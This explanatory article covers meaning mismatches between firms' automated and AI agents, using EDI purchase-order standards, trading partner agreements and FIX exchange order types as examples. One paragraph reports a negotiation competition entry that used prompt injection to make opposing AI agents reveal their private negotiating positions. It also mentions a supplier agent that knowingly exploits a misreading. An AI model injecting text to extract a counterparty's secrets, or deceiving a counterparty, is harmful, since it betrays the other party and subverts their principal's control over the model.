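# Meaning mismatches when agents from different organizations negotiate and transact

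## What a meaning mismatch between two firms' agents is

A meaning mismatch occurs when two parties use the same term but their systems respond to it differently. It does the most damage when software acts on the term before a person sees it, and firms now give such software a growing share of their buying, selling and negotiating. Software that takes actions for someone is called an agent. Today an agent is usually a language model connected to tools such as an order system, a mailbox or a payment account. Older programs that follow fixed rules are better called automated systems. The person or organization an agent acts for is its principal, and the other party to a deal is its counterparty.

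A term's operational meaning is what a system does, or permits, when it receives the term. This can differ between firms even when the dictionary meaning is the same. For example, two companies may agree that a "limit" is a maximum, but one company's order system may compare it with the value of a single order and the other's with the value of a whole year's orders. The companies then have a meaning mismatch, also known as semantic divergence.

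### An approved vendor with a limit of 50,000

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent tells a supplier's sales agent that the supplier is now an "approved vendor" with a "limit" of 50,000. The supplier's agent acknowledges the message, and both firms record the terms as follows.

| Term | Buyer's operational meaning | Supplier's operational meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Has passed screening and may quote | May ship |
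| Vendor | The legal entity that signed | That entity or any of its resellers |
| Limit of 50,000 | Total for the year, including tax | Cap on each order, before tax |

Over the next few months, the buyer's agent makes three requests for parts, each costing 48,000 before tax. The buyer treats these as invitations to quote, because in its terms an approved vendor may only quote. The supplier's agent books them as three orders. The supplier's system checks each order's pre-tax price against the 50,000 limit and lets it through. With 20% tax, each invoice is 57,600, for a total of 172,800. On the buyer's reading, the supplier could bill only 50,000 that year, so the invoices exceed the limit by 122,800.

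Some of the differences cost more than others. If the firms had disagreed only about tax, the supplier could have billed 60,000 at most, and the buyer would have been 10,000 out of pocket. The loss from the disagreement about the period has no ceiling, because every further order can add another 60,000. The disagreement about "approved" explains why the buyer's controls did not help. Its system checks the limit when it issues a purchase order, and the buyer never issued one. If a reseller shipped the third batch, the buyer now also holds an invoice from a company it never screened.

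This is a silent failure, one that raises no error because each side behaves correctly by its own reading. The supplier's check ran three times, and each time it correctly found that 48,000 is less than 50,000. An engineer who searched both firms' logs would find no fault in either. Whoever opens the invoices discovers the mismatch, after the goods have already moved.

### Why a valid message does not settle the meaning

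Engineers have good tools for checking the form of messages between firms. A schema specifies which fields a message has and the format of their values. In the example, it might require a status from a fixed list, a whole number for the limit and a three-letter currency code, and it would reject a limit of "fifty thousand" in words. A protocol adds agreed rules for which messages the parties may send, in what form and in what order. It might require the supplier to acknowledge its terms before the first order, as the supplier's agent did. These tools check syntax, the form of a message, and the message about the approved vendor passes every check.

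A designer can make some of the meaning explicit in the schema. Fields for the period and for tax would have prevented most of the loss above. But the firms may still define the year differently, with the buyer's starting in January and the supplier's in April. New fields settle only the differences that somebody foresaw, and the expensive differences tend to be unforeseen.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and sorted what they offer into three layers: whether messages arrive, whether the receiver can parse them, and whether both sides mean the same thing. It found mature support for delivery and parsing but very little for shared meaning. Two of the best-known protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's A2A, ensure that a message is well formed but not that two agents interpret it the same way. Developers therefore handle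 meaning in prompts and custom code, which adds maintenance work that is easy to overlook, and a counterparty will not normally see that code.

Their example is an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent asks whether the customer means the one in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts, but the protocols have no built-in step for such a question. Such a step would help only if one side suspected that there was something to ask. Anyone who knows that there are two Springfields can see that the instruction is incomplete, but the supplier's agent in the worked example has no such clue. Its order system has only one kind of limit, a cap per order, and the number 50,000 fits it.

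### Where the different readings come from

Mismatches arise mainly from firms defining their terms to suit their own procedures, which differ for good reasons, rather than from carelessness. A large manufacturer may screen suppliers in one department and release orders in another, so it needs a word for a supplier that has cleared screening only. A small supplier with a single step for opening an account doesn't need the distinction.

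Corporate software buying has a similar split. Amazon's cloud division now lets companies give an agent a budget and rules for buying on its AWS Marketplace. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) points out that a company can permit an agent to buy a tool and still need its IT staff to check how the vendor handles company data. The head of one compliance firm told Shao that a single review can test a vendor against 50 to 60 requirements, and in a June 2026 survey 39% of business software buyers named security reviews as the biggest source of delay after choosing a vendor. "Approved" can thus mean that the purchase may go ahead even though the company hasn't decided whether the vendor may touch customer records. A seller's agent that took "approved" to cover both could start importing those records before the company had decided.

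Law and record-keeping also lead firms to use the same term differently. Firms have reason to leave the tax on purchases out of their budgets if they can reclaim it, and to include it if they can't. One company's database may identify vendors by tax number and so count a subsidiary as a separate vendor. Another's may group every subsidiary and reseller under one account, because its sales staff think of them as one customer relationship.

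Terms for consumers can be just as vague. Walmart announced in October 2026 that customers could let an outside shopping agent buy within a spending limit, with $50, $100 or $200 as examples. Rijo (2026) noted in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* that the company did not say whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. Walmart compared the arrangement to adding a cardholder to a credit card, which suggests that the limit could instead cap the outstanding balance, as a card limit normally does. The settings screen may well state the period, so the omission from the announcement is weak evidence about the product. But if the system applies a $100 limit per order and the customer thinks it is monthly, ten orders of $90 would go through and the customer would pay $900.

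Two firms' agents can attach different meanings to the same term even when both are built on the same language model. The model has learned every common sense of "limit" and picks among them by context, and each firm gives its copy different instructions, documents and tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, makes the general point that every running copy of an agent has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. More importantly, much of the operational meaning sits outside the model. In the worked example, the decisive step is a line of code in the supplier's order system that compares 50,000 with the value of one order, and replacing the model would not change that comparison.

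### Lies, misread instructions and injected text

Other failures can lead to the same unwelcome invoices but need different remedies. Suppose the supplier's agent had information that the buyer meant a yearly total and booked the orders anyway. That would be deception, and the buyer's best response would be to seek redress and find another supplier. In a mismatch, both firms can truthfully say what they meant, but they meant different things. A mismatch can become deception during a deal. If the supplier learns of the buyer's reading after the first invoice and keeps shipping, it can no longer claim an honest misunderstanding.

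Or suppose the buyer's purchasing manager had authorized 50,000 per order and the buyer's agent told the supplier that the figure was a yearly total. The two agents may understand each other perfectly, and the error is between the buyer's agent and its own principal. The buyer can find it on its own by comparing the agent's message with the manager's instruction. In a true mismatch, this comparison reveals no error because each agent has followed its principal faithfully, so someone has to compare the records of both firms.

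Prompt injection is an attack in which one party plants text that the other party's language model follows as though its own principal had written it. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a competition led by researchers at MIT ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, with entries from over 40 countries, and one of the high performers, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their private negotiating positions. Filters and access controls are sensible defences against such attacks, but the sentence about the approved vendor contains nothing for them to detect, because the buyer's agent sent it in good faith and nobody tampered with it.

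### How far agents of different firms deal with each other in late 2026

Businesses already let agents commit them to contracts, but in the best-documented cases the other party is a person. The pioneer is Pactum, whose co-founder Martin Rand set out to take the human out of "at least one side" of a negotiation, as Fortune (2021) put it. Walmart, an early client, has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, because the buyers needed to negotiate would have cost more than they brought in. In *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues describe how Walmart instead used a chatbot to negotiate in text with human suppliers.

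Walmart Canada tried a negotiating chatbot for three months with 89 suppliers and five of its own buyers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, according to the conference organizer ProcureCon Supply Chain. It negotiated purchases such as shopping carts and fleet services. *Negotiating with a robot*, from the research institute CWI, also notes that Walmart did not use the system for products on its shelves. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's system now also negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a person still approves the final agreement. PYMNTS reported that by July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were all using AI to negotiate binding terms at scale.

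A human counterparty can reduce the risk of a mismatch. A salesperson who is unsure whether a limit includes tax can call the customer and ask. Many will not, but they know other customers' habits from experience and have some sense of when a figure looks odd.

Purchases where an agent deals with another firm's website or software are newer and spreading quickly. On AWS Marketplace, each company decides how much its agents may buy on their own and can send any type of purchase to a person. An executive at Vanta, a compliance company that works with AWS, told Shao that small, high-volume purchases would become fully autonomous, while deals of seven figures and up would always involve a person.

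Retailers disagree about whether to let consumers' agents use their sites. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse, the consumer agent Meta released in September 2026, from shopping on its site (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon was still blocking outside agents in early December, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Home Depot says it will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for.

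Walmart has gone furthest towards welcoming outside shopping agents. Until recently, an agent signed in with the customer's password and clicked through pages designed for people, a method Walmart calls slow and error-prone. Its new Agent Gateway gives agents a direct machine-to-machine connection. KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* reports that the gateway went live in November, with Muse as the first outside agent able to buy. But only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read, according to research cited in PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). A mismatch can arise through a gateway like Walmart's even if the retailer uses no language model, because the retailer's software may apply one definition of a limit while the visiting agent plans around another.

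Language-model agents from different firms still rarely bargain over real contracts. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for a snapshot of mid-2026, and found that even within a single organization, agents were rarely designed to coordinate with one another. The agents that deal with people outside the firm mostly process documents or answer customers' questions, under strict guardrails. When these systems contain several agents, one usually hands the whole case to the next with its full context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues also saw consumers' agents starting to appear as "users" of customer-service systems, which may be where many firms first encounter an outside agent, whether or not they planned to.

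That snapshot covers a selection of firms and predates both the Walmart gateway and the AWS launch, so it probably understates the position in December. Still, the 180,000 negotiations in the MIT-led competition were an experiment, and nobody had to deliver the goods. Automated systems have a much longer record of mismatches that cost money, because firms' computers were sending each other purchase orders decades before they used language models.

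## Electronic data interchange and the purchase order

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of standard business documents, such as orders and invoices, between firms' computers. Before EDI, a buyer's staff typed an order into their computer, printed it and mailed it to the seller, whose staff typed it into theirs. This could add days to an order and led to copying errors, as Garguilo and Markovitz noted in *Guidelines for the Evaluation of Electronic Data Interchange Products* (1996), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

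Some early formats worked because one organization could dictate them. *The Common Business Communication Language* (McCarthy, 1982) gives the example of the US Social Security Administration, which announced in the late 1950s the magnetic tape layout it would accept for reports of earnings. Two trading companies rarely had that kind of authority over each other, so they agreed on private formats, and a company with many partners ended up with many formats.

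Industry groups began work on common formats in the 1960s. In the United States, the transport industry led this work because a single shipment might pass between a railway, a trucking company and a shipping line, each with its own paperwork. Carriers and shippers formed the Transportation Data Coordinating Committee in 1968 and published their first formats in 1975. In 1979, the American National Standards Institute chartered a committee called X12 to write standards for all industries. European countries were developing their own standard, and a United Nations working party drew on both it and X12's work to create UN/EDIFACT. The International Organization for Standardization adopted UN/EDIFACT's syntax in 1987.

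According to Garguilo and Markovitz, the users and software vendors behind the national standards wanted formats that worked on any hardware and were unambiguous to every trading partner. They got the formats to work on any hardware, but making them unambiguous was much harder, as a single purchase order shows.

### One order and the replies to it

An X12 message has several levels. The smallest is the data element, such as a date or a unit of measure. Related elements form a segment, roughly one line of a paper form, and segments form a transaction set, the equivalent of one document. Each transaction set has a number, and the purchase order is number 850. Software bundles documents of the same type into a functional group and puts the groups for one partner into an electronic envelope called an interchange.

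In X12's *Example 01* for the 850, ABC Aerospace Corporation orders one item from XYZ Aircraft Parts. The main segment is `BEG*00*RL*508517*1001*20000506**NA*IEL`, with asterisks between the elements. The codes 00 and RL mark an original order for a release or delivery. The order number, release number and date follow. NA means ABC doesn't need an acknowledgment, and IEL means it wants XYZ to send its invoice electronically.

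A later segment names the parties. It identifies ABC as the buyer (BY) and gives its D-U-N-S number, a company identifier issued by Dun & Bradstreet. For the other side, X12 has separate codes for the vendor (VN), the supplier or manufacturer (SU) and the selling party (SE). One company may be all three, but a distributor may also sell goods that a manufacturer supplies, under a contract that the manufacturer's parent company signed.

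In the approved vendor example, the buyer meant the company that signed, while the supplier included its resellers. The codes let firms make this distinction but don't require it. If the buyer uses VN for the signatory and the supplier's system uses it for whichever company ships the goods, every message is still valid.

When the order arrives, the seller's software checks its syntax and can automatically return a functional acknowledgment, the 997. In X12's *Example 05*, XYZ acknowledges three orders from ABC. The first and third get the code A, for accepted. The second contains a six-digit date, 180930, where the standard requires eight digits. XYZ accepts that order too but reports the error and gives the whole group the code E, for accepted with errors.

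"Accepted" here refers only to the form of the message. X12's *Functional Acknowledgment*, the official description of the 997, states that the standard doesn't cover the meaning of the information. The US Defense Logistics Agency's *DLMS Implementation Convention (IC) 997 Functional Acknowledgment* (2024) adds that a 997 doesn't indicate whether the receiver can comply with the request. XYZ's software would return an A even if XYZ had run out of the part or stopped making it.

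The seller accepts or rejects the order in a separate document, the purchase order acknowledgment, or 855. In X12's *Example 01* for the 855, XYZ replies with the code AT, which means it accepts the order as it stands. *Example 02* uses AC, for accepted with changes, and *Example 03* uses RJ, for rejected.

| Document | Code | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 997 | A | The order arrived in valid form |
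| 997 | E | The group of orders arrived with errors, but the seller's software accepted it |
| 855 | AT | The seller will fill the order as sent |
| 855 | AC | The seller proposes changes and has put the order on hold until the buyer responds |
| 855 | RJ | The seller refuses the order |

Four of these five codes have "accepted" in their definitions, but only AT commits the seller to the order as the buyer wrote it. A buyer's program that treated AC as a plain acceptance would schedule production around parts the seller had put on hold. X12's own commentary shows how easily the senses of "accepted" can be confused. It uses the phrase "has processed and accepted" both for XYZ's handling of the orders in the 997 example and for its handling of the order in the 855 example, where XYZ has agreed to sell.

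In X12's 850 example, ABC chose the code NA, so XYZ does not need to send an 855. The only "accepted" that ABC receives may therefore be about syntax, which ABC could also mistake for acceptance of the order itself.

Rejection is also less final than it sounds. After XYZ sends RJ, it expects ABC to cancel the rejected order by sending another document, the 860. If the buyer considers the matter closed and doesn't send one, the order stays open in the seller's records. According to NIST's guide for federal agencies, a seller may also send an 855 without having received an order, to announce one that the seller generated itself under an earlier arrangement with the buyer.

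EDI would still have prevented one of the mismatches in the approved-vendor example, where the buyer meant to invite quotations but the supplier's agent booked orders. X12 has a separate document for a request for quotation, the 840, and a supplier's system doesn't normally process an 840 as an 850. The problems with EDI are mostly in the terms inside documents, not in telling one type of document from another.

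### Why a shared standard did not give shared meaning

The committees wrote X12 and EDIFACT for every industry, so they made much of each document optional and offered several ways to express the same fact. In an example from Garguilo and Markovitz, a supplier answering a request for quotation can put prices either in the heading or next to each item. Software that checks only one of those places will miss prices that the supplier correctly provided in the other.

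Dates have a similar problem on a much larger scale. *On Automated Message Processing in Electronic Commerce and Work Support Systems* (Kimbrough and Moore, 1997) printed X12's list of codes for types of date, which had passed 600 entries by December 1996. A buyer who wants goods by 1 June can choose among "Delivery Requested" (002), "Do Not Deliver After" (063), "Requested for Delivery (Prior to and Including)" (074), "Required By" (106) and "Required Delivery" (996). One firm may use 002 for a preference and another may use it for a deadline. The list also includes "Approved" (275), which doesn't specify who approved what, and ends with "Mutually Defined" (ZZZ), which leaves the meaning for the trading partners to agree on.

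The code ZZZ explicitly leaves its meaning to the two firms, and there are similar cases elsewhere. X12 lets a buyer identify a company by a number that only people with access to the buyer's records can interpret. Kimbrough and Moore also quote the handbook of SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, on a message about foreign-exchange deals with a "third party". A fund manager and its bank have to agree in advance on who counts as a third party.

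Firms sometimes gave standard fields new meanings because the standard could not express what they needed. In *Message Management Systems* (1992), Kimbrough and Moore describe a company that often had to tell its partners that a shipment it had reported as sent had not gone out. Its EDI system had no message for this, so staff telephoned. Eventually the firms agreed to use several fields in a non-standard way. This worked for them, but a new partner who read those fields according to the standard would have misunderstood the message without any warning.

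Firms tried to close such gaps with implementation guides, which set out how a company or industry uses the general standard. A guide may make an optional field compulsory, shorten a list of codes or specify where prices go. The US government wrote a single set of guides for all its agencies so that a supplier's bid would mean the same thing to each. But most guides settle meanings only among one company's or industry's partners, and guides can contradict each other.

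Organizations have different rules even for the 997 functional acknowledgment. In X12's example, ABC must correct its own data but doesn't have to resend the order with the short date. Walmart's *997 Functional Acknowledgment* requires a firm to investigate any 997 that reports an error and reprocess the data until it gets a 997 without errors. The Defense Logistics Agency lets its partners report faulty segments only when they reject an order, so XYZ's reply, which reports a fault without rejecting the order, would break its rules.

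Suppose the buyer follows Walmart's rule and the seller follows X12's example. The buyer corrects the date and sends the order again, although the seller has already accepted the first copy. Unless the seller's system recognizes the order number, it now has two orders and may ship twice.

If every pair of firms had to agree on its own definitions, *n* firms would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Ten firms would need 45 and 100 firms would need 4,950, and a 101st firm would add another 100. This is an upper limit, since most firms never trade with most others. Large buyers reduce the number further by writing one guide for all their suppliers. A market with 10 buyers and 90 suppliers has 900 possible trading pairs but needs only 10 guides.

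Buyers get most of the saving, though, because a supplier that serves all ten has to program its system for ten different readings. Hasselbring and Weigand write in *Languages for Electronic Business Communication* that firms had to write new translation software whenever they added a partner, and that this expense kept most businesses out of EDI.

### What the model agreements settled

An implementation guide explains the fields but doesn't determine when an electronic order binds a company. In the 1980s many lawyers doubted that a message could bind anyone without a signature on paper. Firms dealt with this by signing trading partner agreements, contracts that set out how to read their messages and when the messages take effect. The American Bar Association published a model agreement in 1990, and the European Commission recommended one in 1994.

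Under the American model, a document creates no obligation until the receiver can access it on a computer that the parties have named in advance. The receiver must then promptly return a functional acknowledgment (X12 997), which is conclusive evidence that the document arrived. The parties can also list documents that require acceptance as a separate step. A purchase order on that list binds neither party until the buyer has received the seller's acceptance (X12 855).

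If a message arrives garbled and the receiver can identify the sender, the receiver must notify the sender. If the receiver stays silent, the sender's record of the message's contents prevails. This gives the receiver, the only party that can see the damage, a good reason to report it.

Under the European model, the parties give up any right to contest a contract merely because they made it by EDI. The contract is formed when the acceptance reaches the computer system of the party that made the offer. The receiver has to acknowledge a message only if the sender asks. It then normally has one business day to do so, and may not act on the message until it has. If no acknowledgment arrives in time, the sender can treat the message as void after notifying the receiver.

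These rules work well for visible failures, such as a missing reply or an unreadable file. They would have done little about the approved vendor's limit of 50,000, because the figure arrived intact and neither firm disputes it. Unless the firms had defined "limit" in an appendix, a court would have to decide what it meant under the general law of misunderstanding.

### The critics and their alternatives

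Researchers criticized EDI from early on, mainly because the standards lacked any theory of what the messages meant. The linguist Michael Covington, quoted by Kimbrough and Moore, called EDIFACT "a language for depositing character strings into particular places on a remote computer". Each document type had its own structure, so software that could interpret an invoice was largely useless for a shipping notice. Companies had to pay for much the same work again with each new application.

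The long list of date codes illustrates the complaint. Code 073, "Scheduled for Delivery (Prior to and Including)", combines an action, a commitment and a relation to a date, but a computer receives only the number. It can't infer that 073 is related to 074, the code for requesting such a delivery. A programmer has to write a rule for each code, including any the committee adds later.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed an alternative in 1975, before X12 existed. He wanted any organization to be able to do business with any other over an ordinary telephone line, without prior arrangement. His Common Business Communication Language would build messages from nested lists. A request for a price on 100 gross of yellow No. 2 pencils, for example, would be `(REQUEST-QUOTE (ADJECTIVE (PENCILS #2) YELLOW) (GROSS 100))`.

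The word ADJECTIVE lets a program process a message that contains terms it can't interpret. If a seller's program had no definition for YELLOW, it could still identify a request for pencils and reply that the seller had none. Messages that a computer could not yet handle would go to a person in readable form. McCarthy also wanted to allow phrases wherever a number could go, so that a buyer could ask for "the same stock number as last week".

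A program that only partly understands a request can safely turn it down, but filling it is risky. A seller that ignores YELLOW may ship red pencils. A program that skipped the unfamiliar qualification in "vendor approved for quotation only" would be left with "vendor" and might start to ship. The design helps only when a program recognizes that a word is unknown, and in the "limit" example the supplier's program did not.

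McCarthy found the meanings harder than expected. In a 1979 proposal, McCarthy judged that the problem of what computers should be able to express was more important than the well-studied problems of syntax. Even a purchase order seemed to allow endless elaboration. A buyer might want delivery by air but not on a particular airline, unless avoiding that airline would delay the goods by more than a day. McCarthy thought that to handle such terms, programs would have to choose the most standard interpretation compatible with the message. But two firms may have different ideas of what is standard, so this method could reproduce the problem that a common language was meant to solve.

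Kimbrough and Moore took up the project with a formal language for business communication. It separates what a sender is doing, such as requesting or promising, from what is requested or promised. One act can contain another, so a request for a quotation becomes `request(quote(...))`. A firm can then find every quotation it has requested by searching for that pattern instead of maintaining a list of codes. McCarthy (1986), in a letter to Kimbrough and a colleague, welcomed the work but thought that basing the whole approach on a philosophical theory of speech acts was "overkill". The theory did fit the material, because *Speech Acts, Electronic Commerce, and KQML* (Covington, 1997) reports Moore's finding that electronic business messages use nearly the same range of speech acts as people do.

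Kimbrough and Moore tested the language by translating an X12 request for quotation for two deliveries of a circuit component, 10,000 units and then 20,000. They needed eight new terms, among them "delivery", "unit price" and "after", and expected all eight to be useful in many other documents. In X12, each delivery date carried the code 002, "Delivery Requested". They translated the first date as `after('d1', 820604)`, which they define as a delivery after 4 June 1982.

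That is a surprising reading, as a buyer who requests delivery on 4 June may well want the goods on that day or earlier. Somebody still had to decide what "Delivery Requested" meant, and may have decided wrongly, but the formal translation makes that decision visible. A buyer who saw the word "after" could object to it, which is much harder with the code 002. The printed translation also assigns the 20,000 units to the first delivery instead of the second. This is surely a misprint, but the message is still well formed, so a syntax check would not catch it.

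The success of such a language depends on how many basic terms it needs. If every industry kept requiring new ones, its dictionary would grow as X12's code lists did. Kimbrough and Moore's "spanning hypothesis" is roughly that a manageable stock of basic terms, combined by rules, can express what firms need to tell each other. Moore's *Formal Language for Business Communication* summarizes their evidence, an analysis of several EDIFACT documents. Those documents record what firms had already standardized, so they are probably easier to cover than the awkward messages that staff handled by telephone. Even with a small vocabulary, two firms might also use the same word differently.

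Later work focused on the obligations an order creates. Kimbrough, Jones and Eyers (2009), in *Introducing the Fair and Logical Trade Project*, objected that X12, EDIFACT and their successors list the data in an order but don't represent the duties that arise when a seller accepts it. They wrote out an order for 11 bracelets at £15 each as two linked commitments. The seller is to deliver within 30 days, and the buyer is to pay £165 plus shipping within 15 days of delivery.

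A computer could use this formula to work out who owes what on any date, but it would still need a definition of "deliver". If the seller thinks delivery happens when the courier collects the parcel and the buyer thinks it happens on arrival, they will calculate different payment deadlines from the same formula.

Standards bodies tried a less radical approach: keeping the familiar documents and reducing the negotiation around them. In 1997 the International Organization for Standardization published a model for Open-EDI, meant to make electronic trade practical for firms with no long-term relationship. It centered on publishing standard business scenarios that specify who sends what to whom and in what order, so that two strangers could adopt one instead of drafting their own. In *Soft-Coded Trade Procedures for Open-EDI*, Lee and Bons (1996) worked on diagrams precise enough for a computer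 to simulate such procedures before anyone used them. The scenarios and diagrams address the order of messages more than the definitions of the terms in them.

The standards consortium OASIS and the United Nations body responsible for EDIFACT started ebXML in 1999. It used XML, a general format that labels data with readable tags instead of EDI's terse codes. Each firm would publish a profile of the processes and message formats it supported, and software would help two firms combine their profiles into an agreement. Shared online registries would hold the definitions of business terms.

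Readable tags help people find errors, but they can also make a term look clearer than it is. A tag called `<limit>` is easier to read than a numeric code, but it still doesn't specify what period the limit covers or whether it includes tax. Kimbrough (2005), in *EDI, XML, and the Transparency Problem in Electronic Commerce*, accepted that XML's rules for document structure were progress but denied that they amounted to a theory of what the document means. Hasselbring and Weigand warned that if every company invented its own tags, firms would understand one another no better than before. Registries were supposed to prevent that, but a registry helps only if firms program their systems to follow its definitions.

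### Why EDI lasted

The alternatives offered the most to firms that were not using EDI. Kimbrough and colleagues describe a "first trade problem", in which the cost of setting up electronic trading keeps small companies from making even one international sale. A language that needed no prior arrangement would remove that cost. But a large retailer that sends the same supplier thousands of orders a year can spread the cost of a guide and custom software over those orders. Such companies did most of the EDI trade and had the least reason to replace EDI.

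X12 users were reluctant even to change syntax. When the X12 committee adopted EDIFACT's syntax for its future standards, many users expected the switch to cost them money and bring little financial return, so in February 1995 the committee voted to keep developing X12 alongside EDIFACT. A firm that switched alone would also gain little, because it would still need its old system for every partner that hadn't switched.

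EDI's brevity is also easier to justify than its critics first allowed. In *On Lean Messaging with Unfolding and Unwrapping for Electronic Commerce*, Kimbrough and Tan (2000) argued that lean messages are basically right, and even inevitable, because the receiver has to supply part of the meaning from context. By 2005 Kimbrough had concluded that the problem of meaning would never disappear entirely but that firms could do business despite it. Established partners can do so because their guides, contracts and past orders provide much of the missing context, and their staff know whom to call when something looks wrong. Two firms whose software connects for the first time have none of this, even if both follow the same standard perfectly.

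Parts of the rival designs survived. A descendant of ebXML's message delivery specification now carries electronic invoices across Europe and beyond on the Peppol network. But ebXML's system of profiles and registries never became the normal way for firms to agree on terms. Every firm wants reliable delivery in much the same form, but many would have to change how they work to adopt a common definition of "vendor".

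EDI is still in everyday use. Kimbrough and Moore cite a count of about 70,000 businesses worldwide that used some form of it in the mid-1990s. US rules now require X12 formats for most electronic health-insurance claims, and the Defense Logistics Agency's 2024 guide to the 997 is for a 1997 version of X12. SWIFT carried about 2.8 million messages a day in 1996 and more than 40 million in 2021. In Eurostat's surveys from around 2020, sales through EDI-type messages made up roughly a tenth of the turnover of EU firms with at least ten employees, more than sales through websites and apps.

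## Electronic trading: order types and a reused flag

Stock exchanges and brokers also communicate through standard messages, but they have much less time than EDI partners to catch a mistake. A supplier that misreads a purchase order may find out before the goods leave the warehouse, while an exchange can execute an order within a fraction of a second.

A limit order is an instruction to buy shares at no more than a stated price, or to sell them at no less. If nobody will trade at that price, the exchange can keep the order in its order book, the list of orders waiting for a match. Exchanges generally rank waiting orders by price and then by time. A buyer willing to pay $8.00 comes before one willing to pay $7.99, and between two buyers at $8.00, the one who ordered earlier comes first. An order that receives a new time stamp goes to the back of the queue at its price.

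Traders agree that the "limit" on an order is the worst price they will accept. Their misunderstandings are about what an exchange does with the order while it waits to be filled.

### How FIX carries an order

Brokers, investors and exchanges send each other orders in FIX (Financial Information eXchange), a protocol that a group of financial firms started in 1992 to reduce phone calls and paper. A FIX message is a series of numbered fields, or tags. *Rules of Engagement with Orchestra* (Klein, 2025) gives an example order with fields for side (54), quantity (38), type (40) and price (44). An order to buy 100 shares at up to $8.00 would contain `54=1`, `38=100`, `40=2` and `44=8.00`. The exchange sends back an execution report when it adds the order to its book, and another when it fills some or all of the order. Klein's execution report has no field for the order's place in the queue.

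The FIX Trading Community, the industry body that maintains the FIX protocol, deliberately left much of it open. Its *FIX Implementation Guide* calls this flexibility one of FIX's greatest strengths but acknowledges that firms interpret the protocol differently. The guide says that when two firms test a new connection, at least one will inevitably have to change its software.

Firms can also add custom fields. The numbers from 5000 to 9999 are all taken, according to the FIX Trading Community's *User Defined Fields*, so since December 2009 any two firms have been able to agree on uses for 20000 to 39999 without registering them. Field 20000 can therefore mean unrelated things to different pairs of firms. Oracle warns in its documentation that custom fields will lead to conflicts as more parties adopt the protocol.

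Some registered fields are easy to confuse with standard ones. Field 5043 holds the same information as the standard field 21, which tells a broker how to handle an order, but its codes start at 0 instead of 1. Code 1 in field 21 means that the broker may not intervene, but in field 5043 it means that the broker may. A programmer who copied a 1 from one field to the other would send a valid message with the opposite instruction. Field 5031 has the same name as a standard field, "ExpireTime", but contains a number of days instead of a date and time.

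Firms deal with these differences in "rules of engagement", documents much like EDI implementation guides. The FIX specification requires the two parties to agree on these rules (FIX Trading Community (2023)). They typically list the messages a firm accepts, any fields it requires beyond those in the standard, and how it identifies securities. The FIX implementation guide also recommends a glossary, since some firms call a change to an order "Cancel/Replace" and others call it "Modification", and the two can affect the order's identification number differently.

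On one Nasdaq platform, an order waiting in the queue loses its time priority if the trader changes it in any way other than reducing the quantity. Rules can differ even between markets run by the same company. NYSE connects each FIX session to only one of its group's markets, and that market determines which special fields and codes are valid.

### Direct Edge and the place in the queue

Direct Edge ran two US stock exchanges, EDGA and EDGX, which together handled roughly a tenth of US trading in listed shares. In January 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalized both because the rules they had filed did not accurately describe how some of their order types worked (*In the Matter of EDGA Exchange, Inc., and EDGX Exchange, Inc*, 2015).

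The case concerned orders that an exchange could not display at their full price. Suppose the best bid for a share is $7.99 and the best offer, on another exchange, is $8.00. A broker tells EDGA to buy at up to $8.00 and not to pass the order to other exchanges. If EDGA displayed the bid at $8.00, it would equal the best offer, and SEC rules require exchanges to prevent such "locked" markets. Exchanges therefore developed "price sliding", in which they display the bid a cent lower, at $7.99, until the $8.00 offer elsewhere is gone.

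That does not specify how the exchange ranks the order in the meantime or whether the order gets a new time stamp afterwards. Direct Edge's filed rules described a single process, but its exchanges offered three order types, one of which worked differently on each exchange.

| Treatment | Rank while the $8.00 offer remains | When the offer has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Filed rules | $8.00 | Displayed at $8.00 with a new time stamp |
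| Price Adjust | $7.99 | Moves to $8.00 with a new time stamp |
| Single Re-Price | $7.99 | Stays at $7.99 |
| Hide Not Slide on EDGA | $8.00, hidden | Displayed at $8.00, usually with its original time stamp |
| Hide Not Slide on EDGX | $7.995, hidden, but can trade at up to $8.00 | Displayed at $8.00 with a new time stamp, but ahead of almost all other orders |

Suppose two brokers each send EDGA an order to buy 100 shares at up to $8.00. The first order arrives at 10:00:00 without special instructions, so it gets Price Adjust, the default at the time. The second arrives at 10:00:01, marked Hide Not Slide. Both appear in the market as bids at $7.99. At 10:00:05 the $8.00 offer on the other exchange disappears. EDGA then displays both orders at $8.00, but the second keeps its original time stamp of 10:00:01, while the first gets a new one of 10:00:05. If someone now offers 100 shares at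 $8.00, the second broker gets all of them, although the first broker sent the same price a second earlier. The second broker would also have come first if a seller had arrived at 10:00:03, because EDGA ranked the second order at $8.00 and the first at $7.99.

A broker who had read only the filed rules would have expected EDGA to treat both orders alike. The first broker would probably not find out why it missed the trade, because an order can go unfilled for many ordinary reasons.

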